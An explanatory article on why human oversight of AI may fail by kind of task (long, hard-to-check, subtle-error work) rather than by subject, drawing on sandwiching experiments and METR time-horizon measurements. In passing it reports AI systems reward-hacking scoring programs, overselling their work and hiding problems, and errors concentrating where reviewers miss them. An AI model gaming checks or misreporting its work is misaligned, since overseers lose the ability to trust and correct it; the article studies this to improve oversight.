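# Does Oversight of AI Fail by Subject Area or by Kind of Task? Task Length, Checkability and Subtle Errors

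## What does it mean to say that oversight fails by kind of task rather than by subject?

Oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means checking an AI system's work in order to train it, correct it or decide whether to use its output. The reviewer who does the checking can be a person, a person with an AI assistant, or another AI model acting as judge. As AI systems take on harder work, reviewers will at some point stop being able to tell good output from bad. Oversight could fail subject by subject, perhaps in software before medicine. It could instead fail first on certain kinds of task that turn up in every subject: long tasks, tasks whose results take a lot of effort to check, and tasks where mistakes are hard to see.

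### Why people check AI work, and when checking has failed

During training, developers reward the outputs that reviewers approve, so approving a flawed answer teaches the model to produce more like it. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) lists labels, reward signals and critiques as the forms this supervision takes. It uses "scalable oversight" for methods meant to keep supervision reliable after models reach broadly human-level performance.

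Correcting an output is harder than suspecting a fault in it, because the reviewer also has to find the fault. Deciding whether to use the output takes only a yes or a no, but a wrong yes can do serious harm when the system is an agent, meaning one that carries out work over many steps with little instruction. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that nobody can list every sequence of actions an agent might take, so testing before release cannot replace checking during use. People still do much of that checking. In a study of 86 deployed systems, cited in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), Pan and colleagues found that 74% relied mainly on human evaluation.

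In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a talk on supervising hard tasks, Leike (2024) reduced the reviewer's job to a yes-or-no classification without access to the true answer. Experimenters can still measure how well a reviewer does this by planting flaws and counting how many flawed outputs the reviewer rejects. The detection rate is the share of flawed outputs rejected, and the false acceptance rate is the share accepted, or one minus the detection rate.

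In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed short Python tasks with a coding agent. On some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that passed the available checks. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects and handed in the other 43, a false acceptance rate of 61%. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 on 34 of those 43. Defects that participants noticed but failed to fix count as misses, so the detection rate may have been slightly higher than these figures suggest.

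A detection rate means little alone, since a reviewer who rejects everything scores 100%. What the user of the work cares about is how much of the accepted output is bad. Suppose a share *p* of outputs is flawed, and the reviewer accepts a fraction *f* of the flawed ones and a fraction *a* of the good ones. Then the flawed share of accepted work is

$$\frac{pf}{pf + (1-p)a}$$

If *p* is 20% and the reviewer accepts all good work, a false acceptance rate of 61% means that about 13% of accepted work is flawed, which is not much better than the 20% with no review. With a false acceptance rate of 10%, the figure drops to 2.4%. If *f* equals *a*, the formula returns *p*, so review does not reduce the share of flawed work.

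Oversight fails when a reviewer's verdicts on whether work is right are no longer accurate enough for the purpose. A 13% flaw rate may be tolerable in throwaway scripts but is intolerable in drug dosing, so whether a reviewer is adequate depends on how the work will be used.

### One field after another

The view that oversight fails by subject starts from the fact that AI systems are much stronger at some things than at others, which is known as jagged capability. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) collected cases in which AI passed a documented human baseline. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions from late 2023, PhD-level specialists scored 65% and the best model scored 39%, but models passed the specialists within roughly a year. Google DeepMind's systems reached a silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, with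 experts translating the problems into formal language, and gold a year later without that help. In medicine, one AI system correctly diagnosed at least 80% of 304 difficult published cases on which 21 physicians averaged 20%. That comparison favors the AI, because the physicians were generalists who could not search the literature or consult colleagues. When AI did pass the human baseline, it tended to take one to two years.

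The inference is that oversight fails one field at a time, at about the point when AI surpasses the specialists in each. On this view, a person who knows less than whoever produced a piece of work is badly placed to judge it, so once AI surpasses the specialists, nobody is left who can check its work.

Subject expertise does help reviewers, and universities, licensing boards and regulators all divide expertise by subject. In the Python study, the share of hidden defects that participants fixed rose from 17% among self-described beginners to 57% among advanced programmers, though those groups had only six and seven people. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), on university mathematics, argues that telling a valid proof step from a merely plausible one takes roughly the competence needed to have done the work, and often more. Where that holds, people who fall behind AI in a subject also lose the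 ability to check its work.

Being worse than an AI at a subject does not always stop us from checking its work. In an earlier talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike gave the example of chess, where a spectator who understands none of the strategy can still see who won. Systems that perform about equally well can also need different amounts of checking. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed human review at a rate of 39.2% and the other at 29.6%. So even if AI is better than us at a subject, it takes a separate argument to show that we can no longer check its work there. The rival view rejects that inference.

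### How sandwiching builds the picture in

Researchers who want to study outmatched reviewers have the practical problem of finding someone who knows the right answers. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching as a way around this problem, and Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version the next year.

The design involves experts, a model and non-experts. The experts can do the task and judge it. The model has most of the knowledge the task needs but does not reliably apply it. The non-experts understand what the task is but lack some skill or knowledge needed to do it alone. They try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts, who only mark the result at the end. In Cotra's illustration, people with no clinical training try to get sound medical advice from a model that has absorbed more medical research than any clinician, along with many outdated and false claims.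 These laypeople stand in for future clinicians working with a model that has more medical knowledge than they do.

The 2022 experiment used multiple-choice questions with known answers in place of live experts, and participants could only chat with the model. On MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, participants alone averaged 57%, the best model setup 66%, and participants with the model 75%, compared with an estimated 90% for experts. The result was encouraging as a proof of concept, but the assisted group was overconfident. When its combined answer carried the highest possible confidence, it was right only 81% of the time on MMLU.

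The design admits a task only if specialists succeed at it and unaided non-specialists fail. Difficulty then comes from a gap in knowledge, and such gaps mostly follow subject lines. In each of the two groups of five, one participant did too well without help (in the MMLU group, 84% when the other four averaged 57%). The researchers left both out of the results because the design needs non-specialists who fail unaided, and they reported this as a limitation. The same rule also excludes any work that specialists themselves check badly. Leike raised a related complaint that at some point there are no better-informed humans left to hire.

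One of the two tasks in the original experiment doesn't fit well with the idea that oversight fails by subject. QuALITY consists of questions about short stories of around 5,000 words, and any fluent, college-educated adult can answer them after 15 to 30 minutes of reading. The researchers made the questions hard by allowing only five minutes. Specialist training would not have made up for the lack of time, except perhaps training in speed-reading. The researchers dropped one participant from this group whom they suspected of speed-reading.

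### Three features found in every subject

The rival view begins with time. *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, an essay from the AI safety community, describes what its author considers the central case: an AI system takes a great many actions, and oversight fails because people could eventually understand any one of them but lack the resources to investigate each. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* gives a similar account of the models current when it appeared. Reviewers sometimes wanted AI help with long transcripts because the model was doing so much, although humans could understand everything in them. Task length here means the time a skilled person would need to do the task, however fast the AI completes it.

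Checkability is how easily and reliably someone can show an output to be right or wrong. An older post, *The “no sandbagging on checkable tasks” hypothesis*, treats it as the dividing line for training, whatever the subject. It hypothesizes that if a model (short of a wildly superhuman one) can do a task, and people can check whether it has, then existing methods can nearly always get the model to do it. *Ascertaining Learning* draws a similar line inside mathematics. Some results come with a bounded check that takes less work than producing the result, while others, such as the choice of one mathematical model over another, have no such check.

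The remaining feature is error subtlety, meaning how unlikely a competent reviewer is to notice a given error in the time available. It differs from checkability because a reviewer who knows where to look may confirm a subtle flaw in a minute. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found that people reading an agent's step-by-step record missed small errors with large effects. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect more missed errors. Training on human approval discourages the mistakes that reviewers catch, so the remaining mistakes are concentrated among those reviewers are least likely to notice.

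Four software tasks show how far apart these features can put work within one subject. The right-hand column gives a rough match from law.

| What the reviewer faces | Software | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Short task, cheap check | Repair a failing test | Confirm that every case cited in a brief exists |
| Short task, well-hidden error | Change login code in a way that also opens a security hole | Draft a contract whose definitions clause empties the cap on liability |
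| Very long task | Move a company's systems to a new database over a month | Sort a hundred thousand documents for disclosure in a lawsuit |
| No agreed test of success | Choose a research direction for a team | Choose which case to appeal in the hope of changing the law |

To check the repaired test, a reviewer runs it and makes sure the AI has not weakened it. A junior programmer can do that even if they could not have made the repair themselves. The login change also passes its tests, but that does not rule out a subtle error. Each step of the migration may be familiar, but nobody can reread a month of them. As for the research direction, Bowkis and colleagues class steering research among the tasks that lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One experienced engineer could meet all four tasks in the same week, so it is hard to see what a single rating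 of that engineer's ability to oversee "software" would mean.

The rival view is a composite, and no single text appears to state it whole. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, come closest. In their economic model, the line between work that firms can safely hand to AI and work they cannot "[cuts] through professions" according to the cost of verifying each task:

$$c_H(i) = w(S)\cdot\frac{t_{fb}(i)}{S}$$

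Here *t*<sub>fb</sub> is the time until the outcome of task *i* is known, which is milliseconds for a compiler error and years for a venture investment. *S* is the reviewer's accumulated experience, and *w* is the wage for that experience. A firm can afford to verify a task when this cost is below the task's verification budget. Tasks fall into four zones, depending on whether AI can do them cheaply and whether firms can afford to verify them. The dangerous zone holds work that is cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. Catalini and colleagues place a blind spot among the longest tasks agents do, where automation costs almost nothing and verification is infeasible. The analysis therefore covers both length and checkability, but it covers subtlety at most implicitly, because the formula gives the cost of a check and has no term for the chance that the reviewer misses the flaw.

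Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* discusses all three features together, less formally. It reports that AI systems oversell their work and play down problems mostly on tasks that are larger, hard to check with a program, or outside ordinary software engineering. The evidence is personal experience, largely with two Claude models. The essay is mainly about how AI systems behave and does not compare reviewers' accuracy across subjects.

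### What would tell the two views apart

Stated as a claim about data, the disagreement is over where the variation lies. Write a reviewer's accuracy in subject *s* on task kind *k* as

$$A_{s,k} = \mu + \alpha_s + \beta_k + \gamma_{s,k}$$

where μ is the overall average, α the effect of the subject, β the effect of the kind of task, and γ whatever is peculiar to the combination. If the subject-by-subject picture is right, the α terms are large. Once AI outclasses programmers, review of all four software tasks should go bad at about the same time, while lawyers continue to check all four legal tasks well. If the rival view is right, the β terms dominate. Hidden flaws and month-long jobs should defeat programmers and lawyers at around the same stage, and both should still manage the failing test and the citation check long after AI has overtaken them.

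Raw averages by subject cannot show whether oversight fails by subject or by kind of task, because subjects contain different mixes of tasks. Suppose reviewers in every subject detect 90% of flaws in checkable work and 40% in the rest. If 80% of software work and 30% of legal work is checkable, average detection is 80% in software and 55% in law, even though subject has no effect on detection. A fair comparison requires matched tasks and reviewers of comparable skill in their own fields. The Python study partly meets this requirement. The share of hidden defects that participants fixed ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, a wider gap than the one between beginners and advanced programmers. But every task was short, and the study cannot estimate α because it covered only one subject.

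The rival view also risks explaining too much. Bowkis and colleagues accept that science corrects its errors better in some fields, such as physics, than in others, such as psychology. A defender of the rival view will answer that hypotheses in physics are easier to test, so the difference is one of checkability. That may be true, but if every difference between subjects can be redescribed this way, no result could count against the view. The risk is greatest with error subtlety, because its definition refers to what reviewers fail to notice, so explaining a low detection rate by the subtlety of the errors is nearly circular. A fair test has to have one group of reviewers rate how subtle the errors are, and then use those ratings to predict how well a different group will detect them.

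## How is task length measured, and what do the measurements show?

Task length is the easiest of the three features to measure, because researchers can time people doing the task. Most of the measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR uses the time people take on a task as a measure of its difficulty. It then estimates each AI system's time horizon, which is the task length at which METR predicts the system will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%.

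### From timed people to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) bases its measurements on 170 tasks, nearly all from three collections. The first collection has the 66 shortest tasks, which are single steps in a programmer's day. One is to pick out which of four files is a shell script, which takes a person about three seconds. The second, HCAST, has software tasks that take between one minute and 30 hours. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and one eight-hour task is to make a program for testing stock trades run 30 times faster. The third, RE-Bench, has seven machine-learning research problems, each with a fixed length of eight hours. Every task is self-contained, and a program can score the result.

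METR then hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they could. They generally had the same instructions and tools as the AI. The original study drew on more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the length is four hours. This average suits a scale on which going from one hour to two counts as much as going from ten to twenty. The calculation leaves out failed attempts, and only 286 of the 558 attempts on the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded. The researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that nobody had been timed on.

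Next the AI attempts the same tasks. METR connects the model to a scaffold, software that lets it use tools and work through many steps. Kwa and colleagues ran each AI about eight times on each task and counted each attempt as a success or a failure. METR now runs each AI six times per task. If a task has a continuous score, the pass mark is based on human performance. On RE-Bench, for example, it is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. Tasks that are very similar each get less weight, so that a large batch of them doesn't dominate the result.

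Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near-certain success on very short tasks toward zero on very long ones:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-b(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

Here *p(t)* is the predicted chance of success on a task of length *t*, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *b* sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the chance is 50%. *h* and *b* come from fitting the curve to one AI's results.

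Suppose an AI has a 50% horizon of ten hours and an 80% horizon of two hours, a fifth as long. An 80% chance of success means odds of four to one, so *b* times log<sub>2</sub> 5 has to equal the natural logarithm of 4:

$$b = \frac{\ln 4}{\log_2 5} \approx \frac{1.386}{2.322} \approx 0.60$$

A 20-hour task is one doubling beyond the horizon, so the chance of success is 1/(1 + *e*<sup>0.60</sup>), or about 35%. The same curve gives 23% at 40 hours and 88% at one hour. This AI becomes less useful gradually as tasks get longer, and its work isn't safe to leave unchecked at any length in this range.

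The fivefold gap in the example is realistic, since Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. Extrapolating the example curve to a 99% success rate gives a task length of only about three minutes. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Still, the three-minute figure suggests that an AI that succeeds on half of its ten-hour tasks may be far from one whose work nobody needs to check.

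### What METR has found

In the original study, the 50% horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to a little under two hours for OpenAI's o3 in 2025. It doubled about every seven months (207 days, 95% confidence interval 166 to 240). The 80% horizon was shorter but doubled at almost the same rate. Kwa and colleagues were more confident in the growth rate than in any one model's horizon. Tasks that take people equally long can differ a lot in difficulty for AI, so a suite containing tasks that are easy for AI would raise every model's horizon together but barely change the growth rate.

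In January 2026 METR moved to a larger suite of 228 tasks. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the suite consists of 157 tasks from HCAST, five from RE-Bench and the 66 very short ones. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the rest. It then recalculated the horizons of 14 models. Five of those horizons appear below, with confidence intervals in brackets.

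| Model | 50% horizon in minutes, original suite | 50% horizon in minutes, January 2026 suite |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

People tend to quote these horizons more precisely than the data allow. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with a METR researcher, opens with a question about what it means for Opus 4.5 to have a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. By the end of the month, METR had revised the figure to 5 hours and 20 minutes, with an interval from just under 3 hours to just over 12.

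The choice of tasks also affected the trend. With the new suite, the estimated doubling time for models released since 2023 fell by about a fifth, from 165 days to 131, even though the two suites overlapped heavily. It fell because most of the older models' horizons went down while the newer ones' went up. METR thought the added tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

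By then there were few tasks left that the best models failed. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledged that the tasks behind the original horizons had mostly taken people eight hours or less, and that much longer ones were needed. Estimating the task length at which success drops to 50% requires a good number of failures on tasks longer than that. Without them, many different curves fit the results about equally well. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at roughly 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its public results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, on May 8, 2026, it also warned there that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing task suite.

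METR published its next update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), on November 20. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added tasks estimated to take people far longer than the old ones, as well as open-ended tasks that call for judgement, on which the models were weaker. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows about tenfold in a year, compared with a little more than threefold if it doubled every seven months.

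Growth in task length sped up before 2026. The seven-month doubling time is an average over the whole period since 2019. Even on the original suite, METR's doubling time for models released since 2024 was 109 days, or 3.6 months, so the new 3.6-month figure is in line with that faster trend. The absolute task lengths are new, but the evidence for them is weaker because most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, and an estimate of how long a week-long job would take is prone to the usual errors of project planning.

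### Common misreadings

The hours in a time horizon measure how long a task would take a person, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that an AI can work unattended for two hours. METR finds that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go, whereas a person would work through several drafts.

Combining many short tasks does not make a long one. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could each do one without needing to talk to each other. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. By this definition, sorting a hundred thousand documents for a lawsuit counts as many short tasks if each document can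 be judged separately. Whoever reviews the finished job still has a hundred thousand decisions to consider, so there can be a lot of work to review even when each task is short.

At its 50% horizon, an AI often succeeds consistently on some tasks and fails consistently on others, rather than having an even chance on each. METR's example is a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks lasting between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern across 26 AI systems. In 83% of the sets of repeated attempts at a task, every attempt had the same result, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent. Much of the uncertainty is therefore about which tasks of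 a given length the AI can do, and running it again on a task it has failed will often produce another failure.

METR's human times come from people who have the relevant skills but do not know the project, whom it compares to new hires or freelancers. When Kwa and colleagues timed people on real changes to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. The AI succeeded about as often as its time horizon predicted when task length was measured by the contractors' times, but less often than predicted when it was measured by the maintainers' times.

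Such context may explain part of the gap between company data and METR's estimates. Faisal reports that the investor Ramez Naam put 80% horizons on real work at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, while estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times higher. If the companies measured task length by the time their own staff would need, familiarity with the code could account for a factor of 5 to 18. Other causes, such as messier tasks or stricter standards for what counts as done, would have to explain the rest. Kwa and colleagues had already found that, at equal length, AI did worse on tasks they rated as messier, such as those with changing surroundings or limited resources.

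An eight-hour horizon is also weak evidence of how well a model would handle a day's work in a law office, because METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

### How well human time tracks difficulty for AI

Time horizons make sense only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. This is generally true of the tasks in METR's suite. Kwa and colleagues averaged success rates across models and found that the logarithm of human time accounted for about 80% of the variation. METR's formula makes the stronger assumption that difficulty rises by the same amount every time task length doubles.

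Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption. They used item-response theory, the statistics behind standardized tests, which estimates each question's difficulty from who answers it correctly. They then fitted a spline, a flexible curve, relating each task's difficulty for AI to its human time. The curve was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Within that stretch, the time a task takes a person barely helps predict whether an AI will complete it, so a rise in horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller achievement than a rise from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold and look the same on METR's graph.

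To check that the bend was real, Nguyen and Fithian fitted their curves on some families of tasks and predicted results on the others. Their predictions beat the straight-line version on all 12 measures they tried. Most of the improvement came from AI systems of roughly GPT-4's generation, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The two methods almost agree for the strongest systems, so the flat stretch introduces little error into recent figures. But it shows that the relation between time and difficulty can change along the scale. The suite they studied ends at 30 hours, and the relation may not stay straight beyond that, where the newest horizons now lie.

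Their method also gives each AI an ability score before any conversion into human time. After rescaling, these scores match METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² of 0.996). METR's graph therefore seems to track these systems' ability on this suite well, even in the range where its labels in minutes are misleading.

Another weakness is that METR's analysis treats each human time as exact. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in those times through to the final results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed much more. If METR's timings were systematically off by as much as individual people differ from one another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3, up or down.

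Under METR's formula, an error that multiplies every human time by the same factor changes the height of the trend line but not its slope. For example, if the people METR hired were all twice as slow as typical experts, every task length and every horizon would be twice what it should be, but the time between doublings would be the same.

METR's average includes only the people who finished a task. This makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, because someone who gives up after ten hours would have needed longer than that to finish. When ErnestScribbler took the failed attempts into account, horizons rose by 28% to 47%. But METR thinks its times are probably too long, because its workers lacked the context that a professional would have on the job. These two biases have opposite effects, and nobody has shown that they cancel out.

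A bias that grows with task length could also distort the trend. ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, and asks METR for the data to test this. If METR did, the measured lengths of long tasks would be too short relative to those of easy ones, and horizons would be growing faster than METR reports.

When comparing subjects, the uncertainty in the horizons matters more than the stability of the trend, because different professionals would time the tasks in law and in software. If one group's times were too high by a factor of 2.3 and the other's too low by the same factor, one of two equal horizons would appear about five times as long as the other.

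### Success without a reviewer

All of these figures measure whether an AI succeeds, not whether someone looking at its work could tell. METR deliberately built the suites behind its published horizons from tasks that a program can score against clear criteria, so all of those tasks are highly checkable. The horizons therefore cannot show how well a human reviewer could judge the same work without the scoring program, or judge work that no program can score.

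METR needs human reviewers even with automatic scoring, because AI systems sometimes reward-hack, meaning they satisfy the scoring program without doing what the task was meant to require. METR searches for such runs with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people then examine the flagged runs and decide on the final scores. In the January 2026 revision, METR also changed 53 tasks and removed 15, generally because the instructions were confusing, the task was easy to reward-hack or the scoring had errors. An AI's measured horizon therefore depends partly on how well METR catches false successes.

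A failed run counts the same whether or not a reader would notice the failure, so two AIs with the same horizon could leave very different amounts of work for a reviewer. Kwa and colleagues sorted 63 failed runs by cause. In 12 of the 31 failed runs by a version of GPT-4, the model kept repeating an action that did not work, which anyone reading the record would notice. Only 2 of the 32 failures by the later model o1 were of this kind. Mistakes in reasoning or mental arithmetic accounted for 6 of GPT-4's failures and 7 of o1's, and such mistakes can produce a wrong answer that looks finished.

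In the earlier formula for the flawed share of accepted work, a time horizon helps to estimate *p*, the share of outputs that are flawed, but not *f*, the share of flawed outputs that the reviewer accepts. On tasks at its 50% horizon, an AI fails about half the time. Suppose that the reviewer accepts all the good work. If the reviewer accepts 61% of the flawed work, as the programmers in the Python study did with hidden defects, then 38% of the accepted work is flawed. If the reviewer accepts only 10% of the flawed work, the flawed share falls to 9%.

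## Does AI performance vary more between subjects or within one?

METR's own suite covers too few subjects to show how much AI performance varies between them. The broadest attempt to measure this is METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025), which relies almost entirely on existing results from nine benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). These benchmarks had public scores for many AI systems and some indication of how long the tasks take people.

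### Horizons in other subjects

When a benchmark has separate scores for easy, medium and hard tasks, METR can fit the same curve as for its own suite. Many benchmarks publish only an overall percentage, which is too little to work out both the horizon *h* and the steepness of the curve. In those cases METR assumed a steepness of 0.6, roughly the average on its own suite, and looked for the horizon that would produce the published score *s*:

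$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[c_i + \frac{1-c_i}{1+e^{-0.6(\log_2 h-\log_2 t_i)}}\right]$$

Here *n* is the number of tasks, *t<sub>i</sub>* is the human time for task *i*, and *c<sub>i</sub>* is the chance of guessing its answer, such as 1/4 for a question with four options.

Suppose every task on a benchmark takes a person four minutes, guessing is useless, and an AI scores 70%. The formula gives a horizon of about 11 minutes. If the true steepness were 0.3, the same score would mean a horizon of 28 minutes. The human times were also rough. For one set of contest mathematics, the METR researcher Thomas Kwa attempted 28 problems and got 24 right. For competitive programming, he used times he remembered from practicing for job interviews. METR warned that the result for any single benchmark was fairly noisy.

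Even so, the best models had similar 50% horizons in software, graduate-level science questions, contest mathematics and competitive programming. These horizons were between 50 and 200 minutes or somewhat more, and they were doubling every two to six months. On visual computer use, where an AI operates a desktop or a website, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter and about two years behind, but growing at a similar rate. At one doubling every four months, two years is six doublings, or a factor of 64, which fits the measured gap.

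Self-driving improved much more slowly. METR used reports from Tesla owners and counted an hour of driving without the driver taking over as success on an hour-long task. The resulting horizon doubled about every 20 months. METR thought that Waymo, a rival company, was probably far ahead of Tesla, so this figure is a better measure of Tesla's progress than of self-driving in general.

Accountants, nurses and programmers all click through menus, so visual computer use is a way of working rather than a subject. The widest gap METR found is between two ways of working, and it does not show that AI is weaker at accounting than at programming. Inaccurate clicking may explain part of the gap. OSWorld, a paper introducing a benchmark of desktop tasks, examined 550 failures and found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of them, even though the AI had planned the steps accurately. Clicking is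 unlikely to explain the whole gap, because horizons were similarly short on WebArena, where the AI could read a web page's underlying code instead of looking at an image of it.

Those scores are from 2025, and several of the benchmarks are no longer hard. OpenAI reported in December 2025 that GPT-5.2 had answered every question correctly on that year's AIME, an American mathematics contest. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 72.7% on an updated version of OSWorld, a test of computer use, which is about equal to the 72% that people scored on the original version.

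The model's time horizons, however, differ greatly. If a typical OSWorld task takes a person three minutes, METR's method converts the 72.7% score into a horizon of about nine minutes. The same model's horizon on METR's own suite is roughly 12 hours. Much of that difference may come from the length of OSWorld's tasks, since three-minute tasks cannot show whether a model could handle a three-hour one.

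Longer tasks were not always much harder. On Video-MME, a set of questions about videos, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 81.7% on videos under two minutes and still scored 67.4% on those of 30 to 60 minutes. METR suspects that a longer video does not add many steps to answering a question about it. Within software, the price of a freelance job on the SWE-Lancer benchmark did not predict whether OpenAI's o1 would complete it. Task size therefore seems to matter mostly when a bigger task also has more steps that depend on one another.

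METR's comparison happens to hold checkability roughly constant, which helps separate differences between subjects from differences between kinds of task. Apart from self-driving, a program can score nearly everything in it. Under these conditions, the text-based subjects differed by only about a factor of four. But relying on tasks that a program can score also leaves out most of the economy. METR notes that the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States are management and nursing, and that these benchmarks test few of the skills needed for either.

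Checkability may also explain why AI improves faster in some subjects. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures, all of which relied heavily on programming and mathematics. Epoch AI points out that programs can easily check answers in both subjects, which makes them natural targets for reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful outputs. WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine-learning code without external tools, showed no such speedup. This is some evidence that progress is uneven even within programming, although Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data on that test.

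### One subject, scored in different ways

Studies of software work can keep the subject fixed and change only how the work is judged. In *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The model's code passed the projects' own automatic tests about 38% of the time. METR then scored the code holistically, which means reviewing it by hand as its real user would instead of relying only on tests, and judged that none of it was ready to merge into the projects. The changes that passed had inadequate tests of their own, poor documentation or formatting, or other quality problems. METR estimated that fixing them would take a little under half an hour on average, on tasks that took people somewhat over an hour.

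Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 38% success rate on the automatic tests was close to what its time horizon would predict. With a horizon of about an hour and a steepness of 0.6, it should succeed on about 44% of tasks lasting 1.3 hours. Working on real projects therefore does not seem to have hurt its test results much. The fall from 38% to zero came from applying a stricter standard to the same code, although 18 tasks are too few to estimate either rate precisely.

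Later models have done better under strict standards. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that maintainers, the people responsible for a software project, rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to open-source software. They objected to the quality of the code and to breaches of the project's conventions. In October 2026 the coding company Cognition launched *FrontierCode 2.0*, which grades changes on whether a maintainer would merge them. The best score in Anthropic's November comparison was 49.1%, by its own Claude Fable 5.2, so a maintainer would still reject about half of that model's changes, in the subject where AI has had the most training.

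The choice of tasks matters as well as the scoring. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks in METR's original suite on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether a single mistake could ruin the result. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that no model in that study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, and argues that this should have been the headline result because messy tasks are closer to real work. If the messier tasks were also longer, length would explain some of the low success rate. Witkin also identified 35 of the 46 task families taken from HCAST and found that 11 of them already had public solutions. Models might have been trained on those solutions, which would widen the spread of results within software for a reason unrelated to difficulty.

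Newsroom America, summarizing a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of the judgement tasks that Kinniment and colleagues took from AI research for their November 2026 update. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of them useful, though summaries differ on whether the best were borderline useful. Either result contrasts with programming, where the same generation of models can finish week-long tasks. In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR (2026) had used a similar exercise in September, testing Claude Opus 5.5 on a set of rated conceptual arguments before its release.

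These results come from the same subject as much of METR's older suite, so a lack of knowledge about AI research probably doesn't explain them. The score of zero for the designed tests is hard to interpret, though, because "useful to METR's researchers" is a high standard that many designs by qualified people might also fail. The comparison on philosophical arguments is fairer because people did the same job and did it better.

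### What happens with work that researchers choose to delegate

At work, people give AI whatever they need done, including tasks that benchmark designers would leave out because they are inconvenient to score. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reports how AI agents did on tasks delegated by the company's own researchers. Without help, agents completed 46% of the tasks estimated to take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

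Performance varies widely around that average. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). Both kinds of task belong to AI research.

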